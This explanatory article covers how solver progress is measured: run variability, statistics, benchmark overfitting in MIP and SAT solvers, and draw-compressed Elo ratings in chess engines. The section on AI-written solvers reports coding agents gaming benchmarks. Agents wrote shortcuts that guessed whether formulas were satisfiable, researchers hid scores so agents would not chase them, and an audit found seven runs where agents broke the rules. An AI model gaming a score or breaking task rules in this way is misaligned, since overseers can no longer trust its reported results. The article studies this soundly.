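Variability is concentrated in a minority of instances. It is partly a property of the instance, since Adegbindin and colleagues' scores for 38 instances had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the scores published for them in the MIPLIB 2010 study (1 would mean the same order in both). It also depends on the solver, since the rank correlation between SCIP's and Gurobi's scores on 388 instances was only 0.40.

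Luck can even make an instance look newly solvable. MIPLIB listed neos-5045105-creuse as unsolved when the 100 runs took place. Two of the runs solved it, one in 123 seconds and one in almost three hours, while the other 98 did not finish. Someone who had run SCIP once would probably have concluded that it could not solve the instance within four hours.

### Have solvers become steadier?

Koch and colleagues tested whether variability had changed over 20 years. They took the instances that both old and new solvers could solve and reordered the rows and columns of each in ten random ways. For each version, they recorded the smallest number of nodes that any solver in the group needed or had processed after two hours. The variability score is the standard deviation of the ten node counts divided by their mean, so a score of 0 means reordering did not change the node count.

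| | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| **Old solvers** | 0.138 | 0.093 |
| **New solvers, one thread** | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| **New solvers, eight threads** | 0.114 | 0.069 |

On one thread, the new solvers' mean score is about half that of the old ones. Part of the drop may come from Koch and colleagues adding 100 to every node count when they calculated the score. They did this so that a change from one node to two would not look dramatic, but it also lowers the scores of solvers that need few nodes, as the new ones usually do.

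Suppose an old solver needs 1,000 nodes for five orderings and 2,000 for the other five, while a new one needs 10 and 20. Both solvers' node counts vary by a factor of two, but after the addition the old solver scores about 0.33 and the new one about 0.05.

The instances were also easy for the new solvers, which took less than three minutes on the slowest instance that the old ones could solve within a day. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how consistently modern solvers perform on problems that are hard for them.

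### Seeds, paired tests and confidence intervals

Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by running each instance with several seeds and averaging the results. They can also reduce the selection problem by using one set of runs with the old solver to identify the hard instances and a fresh set to measure the speedup. Unlucky seeds in the first set then don't count in the result.

Comparing solvers instance by instance is more precise than comparing their overall averages. Running times can differ by a factor of thousands between instances. This variation would hide a modest difference between solvers, but pairing the results by instance removes it. Giving both solvers the same random seed does not equalize the effects of chance, however, because each solver uses the seed in its own way.

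A confidence interval shows how precise an average speedup is. For a geometric mean, a researcher can take the logarithm of each speedup factor, calculate an ordinary confidence interval for their mean, and convert its endpoints back into factors. The nine total speedups that Koch and colleagues measured from the Pentium III to the modern PC have a geometric mean of 565. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 80 to 4,050. With 105 instances and the same spread, the interval around the algorithm factor of 50 would run from about 30 to 82.

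This rough calculation suggests that chance cannot explain all of a 50-fold gain, though it could easily explain the difference between a 40-fold gain and a 60-fold one. The calculation covers only random variation in the runs and in the selection of instances. A biased test set would shift the whole interval.

Small gains are much harder to establish. If the natural logarithms of the speedup factors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the speedup on a typical instance differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6. A researcher would then need around 400 instances to clearly distinguish a measured gain of 5% from zero. In their paper on academic solvers, Koch and colleagues likewise say that measuring smaller changes takes several hundred instances or more.

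Extra seeds cannot fully replace extra instances. Suppose a researcher has 100 instances. On the logarithmic scale, the true speedup varies between instances with a standard deviation of 1, and luck adds noise to each measured speedup, also with a standard deviation of 1.

| Experiment | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| One seed per instance | Average divided or multiplied by 1.32 |
| Five seeds, averaged for each instance | Average divided or multiplied by 1.24 |
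| Five seeds, wrongly treated as 500 instances | Average divided or multiplied by 1.13 |

Even with unlimited seeds, the margin would stay at 1.22, because the 100 instances might not be typical.

In *A Context-Aware Cutting Plane Selection Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Programming*, Turner, Berthold and Besançon (2023) proposed a new way for SCIP to choose cutting planes, which are extra constraints that help rule out fractional solutions. They tested it more carefully than is usual, running the old and new methods with five seeds on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, and found a 5% improvement in average time.

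Turner and colleagues compared the methods' times on each instance and seed with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether gains outweigh losses. The p-value was below 5%, so a result this strong would be unlikely if the methods were equally good. But if the test treated the five seeds of each instance as independent, the result looks more certain than it is, as in the last row of the table.

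The bootstrap avoids this mistake if the researcher resamples whole instances. A computer draws instances at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original set. It keeps all the runs of each instance together, recalculates the speedup and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

### The flattering effect of taking the best run

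Running a solver several times and reporting the fastest run makes it look better than it is. Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender (2026), in *To Race or Not to Race?*, give an exact formula for two independent runs:

expected time of the faster run = mean time × (1 − G)

Here G, the Gini coefficient, is the average difference between two run times divided by twice the mean time. If every run takes equally long, G is 0 and taking the faster of two runs gains nothing. If a run is equally likely to take 10 or 1,000 seconds, the mean time is 505 seconds, the average difference is 495 seconds and G is 0.49. The faster of two runs then takes about 258 seconds on average, so the solver appears almost twice as fast.

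To see how much this matters, they grouped old SCIP runs in fours, each run with a different seed. A single run solved its instance within four hours in 43.0% of cases, and the best of four did so in 45.7%. On the 113 instances that only some seeds solved, the share was 47.5% for a single run and 70.7% for the best of four. The effect may therefore be modest across a whole benchmark set, but it can be very large on instances near a solver's limit, which a study of progress is likely to highlight.

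Running a solver several times at once can help a user with spare processors, but it uses more computation. In these groups, average use rose from 2.4 to 9.4 processor-hours. A study of algorithmic progress should therefore give both solvers the same number of attempts. Adegbindin and colleagues compared default SCIP with a method that starts the search from five different LP bases at once and stops when one search finishes. The method solved 3,894 runs, compared with 3,792 for the default, and cut the average node count from 2,575 to 1,198. But it used six processors where the default used one, and some of the gain may come from having five attempts. Running default SCIP with five seeds at once would show how much.

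## Do the gains hold on problems the developers had not seen?

Developers can tune new solvers on the same instances that researchers later use to measure progress. MIPLIB and past SAT Competition sets are free to download, and solver teams run them constantly during development. A solver is overfitted to a benchmark library if part of its gain there does not carry over to similar instances that its developers never saw.

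Overfitting makes the newer solver's progress look larger than it is, because developers in 2001 could not tune a program to instances that became public in 2017. In this invented example, the new solver is ten times faster in general but twenty times faster on the library.

| | Library instances | Unseen instances |
|---|---|---|
| **Old solver** | 100 s | 100 s |
| **New solver** | 5 s | 10 s |
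| **Speedup factor** | 20 | 10 |

A study that uses only the library reports a factor of 20, while people with new problems get a factor of 10. The extra factor of 2 is overfitting. Tuning may also account for some of the tenfold gain on new problems, since settings that suit a varied library often suit other problems too.

### How developers overfit a solver

Solvers most commonly become fitted to known problems through the choice of default settings. A MIP solver has dozens of settings, such as how hard to simplify the model before the search and which kinds of cutting plane to add. Developers try many combinations on public instances and ship the one with the best average result. That combination scores well partly because it is good in general and partly because it happens to suit those instances.

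Developers also overfit a solver, without any dishonesty, by keeping only the ideas that help on the library. Suppose a team tries 100 ideas over several years, and none affects the solver's speed on problems in general. On the library, each idea speeds the solver up or slows it down slightly by chance, with a standard deviation of 3%. If the team keeps every idea that gains more than 3%, it will keep about 16, with an average gain of about 4.6%. If the gains multiply, the solver becomes about twice as fast on the library and no faster on other problems.

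A program can also recognise a particular instance, for example by its number of rows and columns, and load settings found for that model. Most people would call this cheating, but there is no sharp line between it and a rule written for "scheduling models of about this size" that in practice applies to only one instance in the library.

### Evidence from LP and MIP solvers

In their study of 2001 to 2020, Koch and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarking became more competitive during the 2010s and that developers tuned their solvers considerably on MIPLIB instances, especially those from the 2010 and 2017 editions. They say this clearly benefits the newer solvers and might lead to an overestimate of progress.

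They ran every program with its default settings, and they point out that developers may choose defaults better now than in 2001. If so, an expert could have sped up the old programs by hand more than the new ones, although the new programs have more settings to adjust. Better defaults are real progress for someone who never changes a setting, but an expert who tuned CPLEX by hand in 2001 has gained less than the factor of 50 suggests.

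The MindOpt adapter, an add-on for CPLEX, shows how much settings alone can change a result. It adjusts the settings of CPLEX 12.9, a version from March 2019, to suit each problem. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX Benchmarking Performance Analysis* (2023) compares the adapter with the default settings on the 240 benchmark instances of MIPLIB 2017, with a two-hour limit. The averages are shifted geometric means with a shift of 10 seconds. The Gurobi figures were taken from Mittelmann's website in December 2023 and were measured on a very similar machine.

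| | Average time | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| **CPLEX 12.9, default settings** | 163 s | 214 |
| **Gurobi** | 72.1 s | 229 |
| **CPLEX 12.9 with the MindOpt adapter** | 59.6 s | 232 |

Settings chosen to fit a library made CPLEX 2.7 times faster without a new algorithm, and moved it from well behind Gurobi to slightly ahead. In the test by Gleixner and colleagues, the virtual best solver also became 2.7 times faster on MIPLIB 2010 between April 2011 and December 2018. The problem sets and shifts differ, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows that fitting settings to a library can produce a gain as large as several years of development.

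It is unknown how much of the adapter's gain would carry over to new problems. Its developers tuned it on an internal collection that included MIPLIB 2017, and they list the settings for each instance. On fhnw-binpack4-48, default CPLEX reached the two-hour limit, while the adapted version finished in 2.65 seconds. Some speedups like this are probably luck, because anyone who tries enough settings on an instance with highly variable run times will eventually get a fast run. According to *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX Benchmarking Performance Analysis*, tuning to MIPLIB 2017 was common among commercial teams, though less so at CPLEX.

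On unseen problems, the factor of 50 for MIP would probably shrink by much less than a factor of 2.7, since a solver's default settings have to work on every instance and cannot fit each one as closely as the adapter's do. Even under the pessimistic assumption that the full 2.7 vanishes, a factor of about 18 would remain.

A tuning exercise by Gurobi gives a rough idea of how much such gains shrink on a wider set of models. In *Gurobi Performance on OET Benchmarks*, Miltenberger used the company's automatic tuner on energy models. Tuning on a sample of LP models with medium running times cut their mean time from 42.3 seconds to 22.7, a factor of 1.9. With the same settings, the mean time on the whole set of 48 models fell only from 510 seconds to 447, a factor of 1.14. Miltenberger called this a sign of a good benchmark, because the models were too diverse for one group of settings to suit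 them all.

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. The full set contains much slower models and some timeouts, and a timeout can hide a gain. The tuner did far better on a narrow family of MIP power-system models, where the mean time fell from 53.8 to 7.3 seconds and every model became faster. A company that solves one kind of model can gain a great deal from tuning, but its gain is weak evidence of how much tuning would help others.

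Spoorendonk (2026), in *Presolve Heuristics in HiGHS*, measured the drop on MIPLIB 2017 more carefully. Spoorendonk extended HiGHS, an open-source solver, with methods for finding good solutions early. An automatic search compared 1,447 combinations of settings on 90 instances and did not use the other 143. The score, the primal integral, is the average distance over a ten-minute run between the solver's best solution so far and the best known one, so lower is better.

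| Instances | Reduction in the primal integral | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **90 used for tuning** | 38% | 23% to 50% |
| **143 held out** | 13% | 3% to 22% |
| **All 233** | 24% | 15% to 32% |

The gain on the full set was nearly twice the gain on the held-out instances, so reporting only the full set would have overstated the gain on unseen ones. The new version did better on 63 held-out instances and worse on 61, so its average gain there came from large wins on a minority of them.

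However, the two groups differed slightly because Spoorendonk drew the tuning instances only from those on which at least one of the new methods had found a solution by itself. The held-out group therefore included all 42 instances on which none had. If the new methods made no difference on those 42, the reduction on the other 101 held-out instances would be about 18%. That is still less than half of 38%, so the selection of instances probably explains only a small part of the gap.

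### Why Gurobi left the public benchmarks

Gurobi withdrew from Mittelmann's benchmarks in August 2024, citing small test sets and the difficulty of detecting over-tuning. It pointed in particular to the use of machine learning to tune solvers, and also said the organisers lacked the resources to validate solutions rigorously.

Gurobi also had a commercial interest in leaving. In December 2023 it led the ordinary solvers in Mittelmann's MIPLIB 2017 table, and the next one, COPT, was 1.74 times slower. A market leader has much more to lose from being overtaken, whether by better algorithms or by tuning, than it has to gain from confirming its lead. But the adapter results support Gurobi's complaint, since a tuned version of a 2019 program had just beaten Gurobi's time on a set of 240 public instances. Buyers now have less independent evidence either way.

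### The SAT Museum

Researchers can test for overfitting more directly with SAT solvers, because each competition adds instances that earlier developers could not have used. In *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues ran 24 solvers dating from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners. Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who created Grasp, one of the oldest of these solvers, had said that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades, and the study was meant to answer them.

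Many download links for the programs no longer worked, and some authors had to search their old computers for the code. Biere and colleagues then patched it for modern compilers and fixed bugs that led to wrong answers, such as built-in limits on input size.

They argue that similar errors affected Fichte and colleagues' contest between old and new computers. zChaff and Grasp both reported that one formula had a solution when it had none. Biere and colleagues found further conflicting answers on both sides of the contest, and say that correcting them makes the new solvers on the old computer look much better. If so, the contest understated the contribution of algorithms. Fichte and colleagues promised to address the errors in an extended version.

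For their own test, Biere and colleagues used 100 instances from the 2002 competition, 300 from 2011 and 400 from each of the 2019 to 2022 competitions. Every solver ran on the same type of machine, a 2.1 GHz Xeon from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. On all six sets, newer solvers solved more instances than older ones, with minor exceptions in the ranking.

Laurent Simon, who helped to start the modern competitions, had objected that the way recent competitions choose instances might favour newer solvers. The 2011 set was the main test of this objection, and solvers showed the same progress on it as on the later sets. On the 2002 set, the 2019 winner came first, followed by the three winners from 2020 to 2022.

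Old and new problem sets are vulnerable to different errors. The 2011 organisers cannot have picked instances to suit a solver from 2022, but that solver's developers may have practised on the 2011 set. The developers had not seen the 2022 set, but its organisers assembled it when modern solvers already existed and may have picked instances that suit them. Progress is large on both sets, so neither error can explain all of it.

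The sets give different dates for some of the progress. All show a jump around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before the search. On the 2021 and 2022 sets, the next big jump came in 2019, but on the older sets it came in 2016, with a smaller gain in 2020. A researcher with only one set could credit the wrong year, and perhaps the wrong technique.

The winners of 2021 and 2022 provide a small test of overfitting. The 2022 winner was a modified version of the 2021 winner, and its developers had access to the 2021 instances. It beat its predecessor on the 2021 set but lost to it on the 2022 set, which neither team had seen. *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact counts and adds two larger or newer sets.

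| Solver | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 winner** | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |
| **2022 winner** | 281 | 232 | 3,930 |
| **2021 winner** | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
| **2020 winner** | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
| **MiniSat (2008)** | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| **Grasp (1997)** | 7 | 15 | 795 |

The 2022 winner trailed by three instances on the 2022 set and led by nine on the 2023 set. Differences this small could easily be luck, so they neither prove nor rule out overfitting. The gain from a year of development can therefore be too small to measure, but all four recent winners lead MiniSat by far too much for luck to explain.

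The 2023 winner's gains depended more clearly on the test set. It solved 53 more instances than the 2022 winner on the 2023 set, but nine fewer on the 2022 set, where it came fourth among the winners. Its main innovation was a better way to replace many clauses (the formula's separate conditions) with fewer by adding new variables, which helps greatly on certain hard combinatorial problems. Several teams had relied on such techniques, and Biere and colleagues note that teams arguably also submitted instances that benefit from them. They ask whether requiring teams to submit their own instances causes a large bias.

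Biere and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest. All of them enter or organise the SAT Competition, Biere wrote several of the winning solvers, and a finding of steady progress serves their interest in the competition. They published the solvers, patches and log files so others can check the results. The choice of competition instances is harder to correct for, because the solvers in the museum mostly won on such instances.

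### Other uses of SAT solvers

People often use a SAT solver as a component of a larger program instead of giving it one formula at a time. Biere and colleagues summarise three studies of such uses and report mixed results.

Bruno Dutertre compared MiniSat with solvers from 2019 on bit-vector problems, which come from reasoning about computer arithmetic. The newer solvers did better than MiniSat, but they ranked differently than in the competition; the competition's second-best solver, for example, finished seventh.

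Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested competition winners from 2016 to 2020 on MaxSAT, where the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible when they cannot all hold. A MaxSAT program typically calls a SAT solver many times on slightly different formulas. The winners showed no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of instances. Marques-Silva was one of the sceptics the museum was meant to answer, so this study also had an author with a stake in the dispute.

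In the third study, by contrast, the modern solver CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin at finding all variables that have the same value in every solution, although this task also requires many related calls.

A solver can improve in competitions but become slower as a component of a larger program. Suppose a new solver spends one second simplifying each formula, which makes the search ten times faster. A formula that took 100 seconds now takes 11. But a program that calls the solver 1,000 times, on formulas that each took a tenth of a second, now needs 1,010 seconds instead of 100. Real solvers limit their effort on easy formulas, so the loss would be smaller, but the competition gives developers little reason to care about very short runs.

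The museum therefore supports a claim of gains on single, difficult formulas of the kinds people submit to competitions, but it does not establish that MaxSAT users have gained as much since 2008.

### Solvers written by AI agents

AI agents can try thousands of changes and measure each one, which makes overfitting easier and faster. Outside solver research, *AgentSWE* (2026) found that when coding agents tried to improve other AI agents, their chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the cases those coding agents could see but only 1.8 on held-out cases from the same pool. Claims about AI-written solvers therefore depend on which instances the agents used.

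*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, an Nvidia system in which AI agents rewrite whole SAT solvers. It started from five solvers entered in the 2024 competition. Over 70 rounds, the agents changed the code, ran it on that competition's 400 instances and used the results to plan the next change. Yu and colleagues then tested the finished solvers on the 2025 set.

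The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 instances, while the top two entrants of the 2025 competition solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The agents had not used these instances, so the gains are much better evidence than a score on the 2024 set. However, Yu and colleagues ran the test themselves, after the competition.

To limit overfitting, they also banned optimisations for specific instances and hid the PAR-2 score from the agents until after round 33, to stop them from chasing the score instead of improving the solver. In an early trial of 20 rounds without such fixed rules, seven rounds failed and eight produced much worse solvers. Some agents wrote shortcuts that guessed whether a formula had a solution.

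The 2025 winner had used language models to improve its code, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026). Yu and colleagues present their result as a win over human-designed solvers, but the test compares two ways of using AI at least as much as it compares AI with people. Results in such tests also depend on the strength of the opponent. With AutoSAT, in which a language model rewrites a solver's search rules, Sun and colleagues beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 test sets, but the stronger solver Kissat on only four.

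Green and colleagues made recognizing the problem their goal. They sorted 31,809 formulas from two decades of competitions into 189 families and had AI agents write a separate solver for each family. The agents could see 80% of a family's formulas. A separate server also ran each solver on the withheld 20%, but the agents never saw those results and had no general internet access.

For each family, Green and colleagues compared the best specialist with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the visible formulas. On the withheld formulas, the specialists' PAR-2 scores, which included the time to check their answers, were on average five times lower. Because PAR-2 penalises formulas not solved within the 600-second limit, these ratios are not pure speedups.

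The specialists transferred well to new formulas from their own family. The median ratio of the withheld score to the visible score was 1.01, against 1.00 for the competition winners, which had not trained on the split. The worst failure was in the coloring-clique family, where the specialist's average score on the withheld formulas was 10,000 times worse than the ordinary solver's. Those formulas included the family's only one with shuffled variables and clauses. Without it, the specialist was twice as good as the ordinary solver. An audit of all the runs found seven in which agents had broken the rules, and Green and colleagues repeated those runs.

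The specialists were never meant to transfer to other families. About 97% of them check whether a formula has the expected structure, and most reject formulas from other families. Green and colleagues also tried specialists inside five real systems, on new targets that had supplied no formulas for development. The specialists beat the systems' existing tools in two of the five. Some of those tools had advantages that the test formulas did not capture, such as reusing work between related calls.

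Combining specialized solvers complicates the measurement of progress. Green and colleagues built a general solver from more than 100 prototypes, and it won what they call the SAT track of the 2026 competition, presumably the ranking for formulas that have a solution. A different program, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the main track overall, solving 276 instances according to the German university KIT (2026).

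Suppose a combined solver is 100 times faster on problem families it recognises and no faster on anything else. If those families make up 20% of a test set, the geometric mean speedup is 100^0.2, or about 2.5, although no single problem is solved 2.5 times faster. This average mostly reflects how much of the test set the organisers drew from familiar families, even if every formula is new.

### Hidden, fresh and held-out instances

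Hidden instances are the most obvious remedy, because nobody can tune a program to a problem they cannot obtain. Solver companies already have large private collections, and Miltenberger says that Gurobi's defaults have been tested on thousands of models. But outsiders cannot check whether a private set is balanced, which was part of the problem with the unnamed 99 instances of 2018. An independent organiser could solve this, but would have to run every program itself.

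Even hidden instances become a less reliable test if developers keep learning how their programs score on them. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions, and each version's average on the hidden set differs by chance with a standard deviation of 3%. The best-scoring version will look about 6% faster than it is. An organiser can limit this effect by allowing few submissions and replacing the instances regularly.

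The SAT Competition still required every main-track team to submit 20 new instances in 2026. New instances limit tuning, but the 2023 results suggest that the entrants' choice of problems can still bias the set. Biere and colleagues report a limit of 14 instances per research group in recent years, but this does little to prevent bias if many groups favour the same technique. Organisers could reduce the bias by taking more instances from people who do not enter solvers.

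A held-out split takes the least work, since it needs no new instances. It works well in a project such as Spoorendonk's, where one person controls the tuning from the start. It cannot be applied retroactively to commercial solvers, because their developers have already seen all of MIPLIB 2017. Each family of instances should stay on one side of the split. If near-copies of a model appear on both sides, the test measures whether gains carry over to another copy, not whether they carry over to a new kind of problem.

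Researchers can also tune the old program as much as the new one, as *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) recommends for baselines. For solver progress, this would mean tuning a 2001 program on part of MIPLIB before comparing it with a 2020 program on the rest. The result would then depend more on the algorithms and less on which program had already been tuned on similar problems, though tuning cannot add methods that the old code lacks.

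The cleanest test for MIP would use instances that first became public after both groups of solvers were finished. The programs Koch and colleagues tested date from 2020 or earlier, so the delayed MIPLIB 2024 could supply such instances once it appears. The result would probably understate the gains, because people tend to submit models that are hard for recent solvers.

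## What does an Elo gain mean when most games are drawn?

The Elo formula links the rating gap between two chess engines to the share of points each one scores, with a draw worth half a point. If engine A's rating is Δ points above engine B's, A's expected share of the points is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Equal engines should each score 50%. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. Testers use the formula in reverse. If A scores a share s of the points, the measured gap is:

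Δ = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

A score of 75% implies a rating gap of 191 points. A score of 100% implies an infinite gap, so hippke's match of 1,000 straight wins over Rebel 6.0 produced no finite rating difference.

The Elo formula gives only the difference between two engines' ratings. To reach a rating such as 3,600, testers fix one engine's rating and add up the measured gaps from there. The formula uses only the total score, so an engine that scores 75% comes out 191 points ahead of its opponent whether it has 75 wins and 25 losses or 50 wins and 50 draws.

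### The ceiling on a rating gap

Suppose a share D of the games ends in draws and the stronger engine wins all the others. Its score is (1 − D) + D/2, or 1 − D/2, and its opponent's is D/2. The formula then gives the largest gap that a match with this many draws can show:

Δ = 400 × log10((2 − D) / D)

The last column of the table shows the gap when the stronger engine instead wins three games for every one it loses.

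| Share of draws | Largest possible gap | Gap with three wins per loss |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | no limit | 191 |
| **50%** | 191 | 89 |
| **75%** | 89 | 44 |
| **90%** | 35 | 17 |
| **98%** | 7 | 3 |

Elo compression is the shrinking of measured rating gaps as draws become more common. It can hide a large improvement, because even a perfect player can only draw against an opponent that makes no losing mistake. If an old engine can draw 98 of 100 games against any opponent, a new engine that wins the other two is 7 points ahead of it, and a far better engine built ten years later would also be 7 points ahead of the old one.

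A gap of 7 Elo points can still be statistically clear. A match with 20 wins, 980 draws and no losses gives a gap of that size, and if the two engines were equally good, the same side would win all 20 decisive games in only about two of every million such matches.

The ceiling also affects matches between very unequal engines. In *Real engine ELO*, a forum discussion about whether engine ratings are inflated (De Billoëz, 2026), Peter Berger reported that the much weaker engine Crafty always manages a draw within about ten slow games against the latest version of Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero. If Crafty draws one game in ten and loses the rest, the measured gap is 512 points, however far apart the engines are on a rating list.

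Stockfish's developers say that top engines now draw nearly 100% of their games against similar opponents from balanced openings, especially in longer games. A contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, says the developers stopped using balanced openings to measure progress in June 2023 because decisive games had become too rare to be worth the computing time. They now use openings that favour one side, which leave more room for an Elo gap between engines.

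Even so, the reported gains look modest. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17 while winning four times as many game pairs (two games from the same opening with colours reversed) as it lost. Stockfish 19, also from 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs as it lost.

### One match, three rating gaps

John Kominek, who tests engines as a hobby, posted results in the same forum discussion from a match in which Stockfish 11 played itself. One side searched about 537 million nodes (positions examined) per move, and the other searched half as many. The side with more nodes also had twice as much memory for storing results. In 648 games, it won 122, drew 487 and lost 39.

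By total score, the larger search was 45 points stronger. If the draws are left out, the formula gives 198 points.

The 45-point gap predicts that the larger search would again score about 56% in another match under the same conditions. It does not measure how much better the moves were in a way that can be compared across matches. With 75% draws, the gap could not have exceeded 88 points even if the larger search had never lost. Between two weak engines that rarely draw, a 45-point gap would reflect a much lower ratio of wins to losses.

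The figure of 198 means that the side with the larger search won 76% of the decisive games. That side would not score 76% of the points overall, because the figure leaves out the three quarters of games that were drawn. The figure is also no more certain than the lower one. If the games were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 45 ± 13 and 198 ± 63, so the margin of error grows proportionally slightly more than the estimate.

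Statisticians have built rating models with an explicit parameter for draws. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, describe two common ones:

- **Rao and Kupper (1967).** A game is a draw when neither player outperforms the other by more than a certain threshold.
- **Davidson (1970).** The probability of a draw is a constant, κ, times the square root of the win probability multiplied by the loss probability.

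Applied to Kominek's match, they give very different gaps.

| Method | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| **Elo, with a draw as half a point** | 45 |
| **Rao and Kupper** | 112 |
| **Davidson** | 198 |

For a match between two players, Davidson's model gives the same rating gap as the decisive games alone. The draws affect only the model's draw parameter, κ, which is about 7 here.

The match cannot show which draw model is right, because each model has two adjustable numbers and can fit any mixture of wins, draws and losses exactly. Adding a third player makes a test possible. If A wins three games for every loss to B, and B does the same against C, Davidson's model predicts that A will win nine games for every loss to C. The threshold model generally predicts a different ratio, so a tester with enough games could see which model fits better.

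### What a draw parameter corrects

Chess federations update ratings after each game by adding a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. Two equally rated players who draw keep their ratings, as Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. This procedure has no parameter for how common draws are, but Szczecinski and Djebbi proved that it implicitly makes an assumption about them.

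Let p be the expected score from the Elo formula. The update rule corresponds to a model in which the player wins with probability p², loses with probability (1 − p)² and draws with probability 2p(1 − p). For equal players, this gives 25% wins, 50% draws and 25% losses. Under this model, the gap calculated from decisive games alone should be twice the Elo gap. In Kominek's match it was 4.4 times as large, because there were far more draws than the model predicts.

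Szczecinski and Djebbi replaced Elo's implicit 50% draw rate between equal players with Davidson's κ, a parameter that testers can set to match the draws they observe. Equal players then draw a share κ/(2 + κ) of their games, so a κ of 2 gives Elo's 50% and a κ of 18 gives 90%. They tested the method on ten seasons of English football, where fewer than half of games are drawn. It predicted results somewhat better than the unadjusted Elo model, but a simple adjustment to the Elo predictions worked almost as well.

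The main correction is therefore to the predicted numbers of wins, draws and losses. Davidson's model also removes the ceiling, but its critics consider the result misleading. An example in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) compares two matches that both end 48–24:

| Wins | Draws | Losses | Davidson's strength ratio | Same ratio in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 120 |
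| 32 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 241 |

Davidson's model doubles the strength ratio because the second match contained draws, although many people would take frequent draws as a sign that the players are close in strength. Edwards proposes estimating strength first, without the draw parameter, and then fitting the draws. This again treats a draw as half a win, which brings back the ceiling.

Removing the ceiling also makes the gap depend heavily on a few losses. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 79 draws and 2 losses. The ordinary Elo gap is 60 points and Davidson's is 391. If one of the draws had been a loss, the Elo gap would have fallen to 56 and Davidson's to 321. With no losses at all, Davidson's gap would be infinite.

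A single draw parameter also cannot represent players who draw more often as they improve. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, added a term for this and fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open. Without White's advantage, two players both rated about 1500 would draw 23.8% of their games under this model. For two players both rated about 1850, Glickman gives 48.9%, but the published formula and parameters give about 28%. The printed calculation seems to leave the players' strength out of the terms for a win and a loss.

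The new term clearly improved the fit, so the finding that stronger players draw more does not depend on that calculation. However, the formula models human tournaments and cannot be applied unchanged to engines. For two engines rated 3,600, it would give about 57% draws, well below what Stockfish's developers report from balanced openings.

### Why self-play can put engines in the wrong order

In January 2023, Kominek measured how several versions of Stockfish improved when they searched more nodes per move. The games began from 324 starting positions that rearrange the bishops, knights and queens on each side. At up to 262,144 nodes per move, each engine played every other engine within about 1,000 Elo points of it. Above 262,144 nodes, each version played only against itself with different numbers of nodes, up to about 537 million.

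The Elo ratings of versions 10 and 11 rose above 4,000 with no clear limit. Those of versions 12 to 15.1 rose more slowly and levelled off near 3,600. The newer versions evaluate positions with a small neural network, whereas the older ones use handwritten rules. Kominek found that the newer versions could always draw some of the games, so even a much larger search could not gain a large rating lead over a smaller one.

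The ratings suggest that the older versions are hundreds of points stronger, which is wrong. An invented example shows how the error arises.

| | Engine P | Engine Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating with a small search** | 3,300 | 3,350 |
| **Gain per doubling in self-play** | 50 | 20 |
| **Rating after ten doublings** | 3,800 | 3,550 |

P finishes 250 points ahead, so the Elo formula predicts that it would score 81% against Q. But P and Q never played each other with large searches. The Elo gain from each doubling measures how well an engine exploits the mistakes of the same engine with half the search. Q may gain less because it makes fewer mistakes with a small search, and it could well win a direct match.

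Version 10 even rated slightly above version 11 in the experiment. In a later direct match, in which each version searched about 537 million nodes per move, version 11 won 123 games, drew 475 and lost 50, a lead of 39 Elo points. Kominek had no doubt that version 15.1 would beat version 10 heavily under equal conditions.

More self-play games would not correct the order, since they would only measure the same gaps more precisely. Kominek recommends many matches between different versions at every search size. The combined ratings are still a compromise, because results from versions up to 11 stretch the scale and results from later versions compress it. The apparent value of a faster computer depends on which engine the tester runs on it, which affects any split of progress between hardware and software.

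### Longer games shrink the gaps

De Billoëz started the discussion because Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3,800 on the blitz list of CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines, but only 3,600 on its list for slower games. Kominek replied that the lists are separate pools of results, so the 200-point difference does not mean that Stockfish plays better with less time. But rating gaps between engines within a list tend to be larger when games are faster.

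With more time, both engines make fewer losing mistakes and more games end in draws. Suppose the stronger engine always wins three games for every loss. If 40% of the games are draws, it leads by 108 Elo points. If longer thinking raises that share to 80%, its lead falls to 35.

The pattern reverses in extremely fast games, because the engines become too weak to exploit each other's mistakes. For Stockfish 12 and later, Kominek's tests found the largest differences between versions at about 16,000 to 262,000 nodes per move. Kominek estimates that an engine on tournament hardware searches around 137 billion nodes per move in a classical game, at least 500,000 times as many.

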